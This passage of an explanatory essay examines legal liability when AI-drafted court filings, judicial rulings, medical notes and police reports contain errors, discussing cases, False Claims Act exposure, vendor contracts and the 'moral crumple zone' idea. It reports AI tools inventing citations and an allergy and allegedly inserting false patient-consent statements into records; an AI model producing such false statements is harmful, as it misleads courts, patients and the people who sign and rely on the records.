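In Kohls v. Ellison, the signer was an expert witness, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Minnesota's attorney general relied on his declaration to defend a state law against election deepfakes. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for another, as Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) recount in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion*. Hancock explained that he had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to himself, and that the model had apparently filled in the references. In Draft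 One, by contrast, the software leaves bracketed blanks for the person to fill in.

In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and didn't let the attorney general replace it with a corrected one. Nobody paid a fine, but the state lost its expert's evidence over errors that its lawyers said they hadn't known about. The judge warned lawyers that they may have to ask experts whether they used AI and how they checked its output, in a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). In August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma, Washington, excluded another expert over invented academic citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

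In the summer of 2025, federal judges Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey issued rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who weren't in the case. Both judges told the committee's chairman that the rulings had not gone through their usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025). One said an intern had used the AI and the other said a clerk had, but The Washington Times (2025) points out that the judges signed the rulings.

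Both judges withdrew their orders and tightened their procedures. Neither paid anything, because Rule 11 covers lawyers and parties, not judges, and judges are immune from damages for their rulings. A lawyer who offered the same explanation would probably have faced a sanction.

A client can lose an appeal because his own lawyer missed an error, even when the opposing lawyer and the judge missed it too. In a California dispute over a pet dog, a woman's lawyer cited two invented cases, and the man's lawyer copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that the appeals court agreed that the trial judge had made a mistake but still ruled against the man, because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

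### Doctors: injury and billing

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused an injury, so a false note isn't enough by itself. In Fox and colleagues' audit, a scribe invented an aspirin allergy. If a doctor signed that note unread, and an emergency team later withheld aspirin during a heart attack, the patient could argue that the doctor's carelessness caused the harm, but would still have to show that aspirin would have made a difference.

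The doctor would gain little by arguing that the software invented the allergy, since reading the note would have exposed the error. A hospital is usually also liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, so the patient would probably sue both. There seems to be no published malpractice decision yet in which the outcome depended on an ambient scribe's mistake.

False notes can also hurt a doctor who treated the patient well. If a note of a telephone call describes a physical examination, the patient's lawyer can question whether the rest of the note is true.

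A billing error can create liability even if no patient was injured. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 or more per claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Carelessness can make a warrant affidavit easier to defend, but a doctor who deliberately never reads the notes that support a bill comes close to meeting the law's definition of "knowingly".

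Suppose an AI scribe adds conditions that a doctor didn't treat, and Medicare overpays $40 on each of 200 visits, for a total loss of $8,000. Triple damages would be $24,000, but the penalties could in theory reach $2.8 million. The practice wouldn't normally owe damages or penalties for an honest mistake that the doctor overlooked, but it would have to repay the $8,000 once it found out.

Hospitals have a financial interest in fuller notes. A Sharp HealthCare doctor, quoted by the scribe's maker, Abridge (2025), said the software picks up conditions that clinicians treat but might not have recorded, which helps Sharp "realize more of the value of what we deliver". Billing for such a condition is proper if the clinician treated it. The employer gets most of the extra revenue, but the clinician vouches for the claim by signing the note.

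### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Sharp, a health system in San Diego, is also the defendant in the best-known lawsuit about a false statement in an AI-drafted note. Jose Saucedo says he learned from his medical notes that a clinic had used Abridge's app to record his July 2025 appointment. KPBS (2025) reports his claim that the software automatically added statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this hadn't happened.

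Saucedo filed the proposed class action in November 2025. He wants damages and an amended medical record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so a large class could make the case very expensive. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the case was still open in April 2026. No court seems to have decided whether the allegations are true. Patients brought a similar case in April 2026 against two more California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare.

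If Saucedo is right, this error was unusually easy to catch, because the clinician knew without a recording whether they had asked for consent. But clinicians soon stop noticing a sentence that appears in every note, and whoever put it there made the same false statement possible in thousands of records. EMARKETER notes that Abridge gives clinicians scripts for requesting consent, which would help the company argue that the clinic was at fault.

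### Police: "the AI wrote it"

Police departments usually punish lying much more severely than carelessness, and many treat firing as the normal penalty for a deliberate lie in a report. An officer who signed the false sentence about threats to a woman's life would therefore have a strong reason to blame the software.

This could be a good defence against a charge of dishonesty, because the department must normally show that the officer knew the sentence was false. A saved first draft would support the officer's account if it contained the sentence, but the defence would fail if it didn't.

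The same explanation is close to a confession if the charge is neglect. It can also show that the attestation was a lie. An officer who typed a name under "reviewed the report in detail" 20 seconds after opening the draft lied about the review, even if nothing the officer said about the woman was a lie.

The harder case is an officer who noticed the false sentence and left it in because it helped justify an arrest. The officer's explanation and the first draft would look the same as if the officer had missed the error. Only other evidence, such as a correction the officer made two words away in the same sentence, might show that the officer had noticed it. No published disciplinary decision seems to have addressed any of these questions yet.

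Officers rarely pay when someone sues them. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied dozens of American police agencies and found that governments paid 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. But officers do risk their jobs and, as prosecutors in King County warned, their reputation for honesty in court.

### What vendors owe

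Vendors' contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. Axon's standard agreement has limited the company's liability for a service to what the customer paid for it over the previous 12 months, and has excluded indirect losses. If a city paid $200,000 a year for the software and then paid $2 million to a man arrested because of a false statement in a report, it could recover at most $200,000 from Axon, and only if it proved that Axon had broken the agreement. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT warn that output may be wrong and tell users to check it, with human review where appropriate.

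The arrested man never agreed to Axon's terms, so they don't bind him, but he would face other obstacles in suing the company. American courts have often doubted that software counts as a product under the strict liability rules that cover, say, a faulty ladder. Axon would also argue that the officer's signature broke the chain of causation between the software and the arrest. No vendor paid in any of the lawyers' cases above, even when the tool was sold specifically for legal research.

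European law is moving in the opposite direction. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, and it covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It might help a patient injured by a false medical note, but it wouldn't obviously help someone who spent a night in jail because of a false police report, since it covers injury and damage to property or data, not lost liberty.

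A vendor may also depend on the signer to avoid regulation. In Great Britain, AI scribes that summarise fall outside the medical-device rules because a doctor reviews their output. That review also protects the vendor from blame if something goes wrong.

### Is the signer a shield?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the system, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left them out of practice and then put them in a confusing emergency.

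Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, applied a similar argument to law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Such policies let an agency use a risky tool on the assumption that the person overseeing it will catch its errors, but research suggests that people often can't. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person for the errors. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it effectively.

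The main reply is that people check when they can't pass the blame to anyone else. The officer is often the only person who can compare a draft with a memory of the scene. If the sergeant, the department and Axon all share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked. The local lawyers in Withers apparently relied on the visiting lawyers in this way.

An experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000 supports part of this reply. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They made fewer automation errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded, didn't help. Telling police officers they are responsible for every word may therefore do little if their department mainly praises them for saving time.

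Lawyers fit Elish's description poorly. Most chose the tool, decided how long to spend and could have looked up each case in minutes, so it is fair to hold them responsible. It is less clear whether holding them responsible makes them check, given 361 decisions in just over nine months.

The foreclosure affidavits are stronger evidence against the reply. Each signer swore a personal oath, so responsibility was about as undivided as it can be, yet they signed unread documents for years because the job allowed a minute for each. But the signers didn't protect the companies in the end. Stephan's answers under oath led investigators to his employer. A named signer can expose an institution as well as protect it, provided somebody can ask how the work was done. A guilty plea or a quiet settlement usually prevents those questions.

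Of the three professions, police officers come closest to being what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people who are blamed when an automated system they barely control fails. The department buys the software, decides whether to turn off the deliberate errors meant to check that officers proofread, and may give an officer a user role that can generate drafts but not play the footage. Blaming that officer alone for a sentence the software transcribed wrongly would fit Elish's description.

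Holding the institution responsible too doesn't have to excuse the signer. Rule 11 makes law firms jointly responsible for their lawyers, and when Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report, no one argued that this made its staff blameless. It is harder to decide when an institution has done enough. Under the Delaware approach, a police department could cite a written policy and the 17-minute training video from the Manchester trial. A better test would be whether officers had time to check their drafts and access to the recordings, and whether the department had ever compared a sample of signed reports with the footage.
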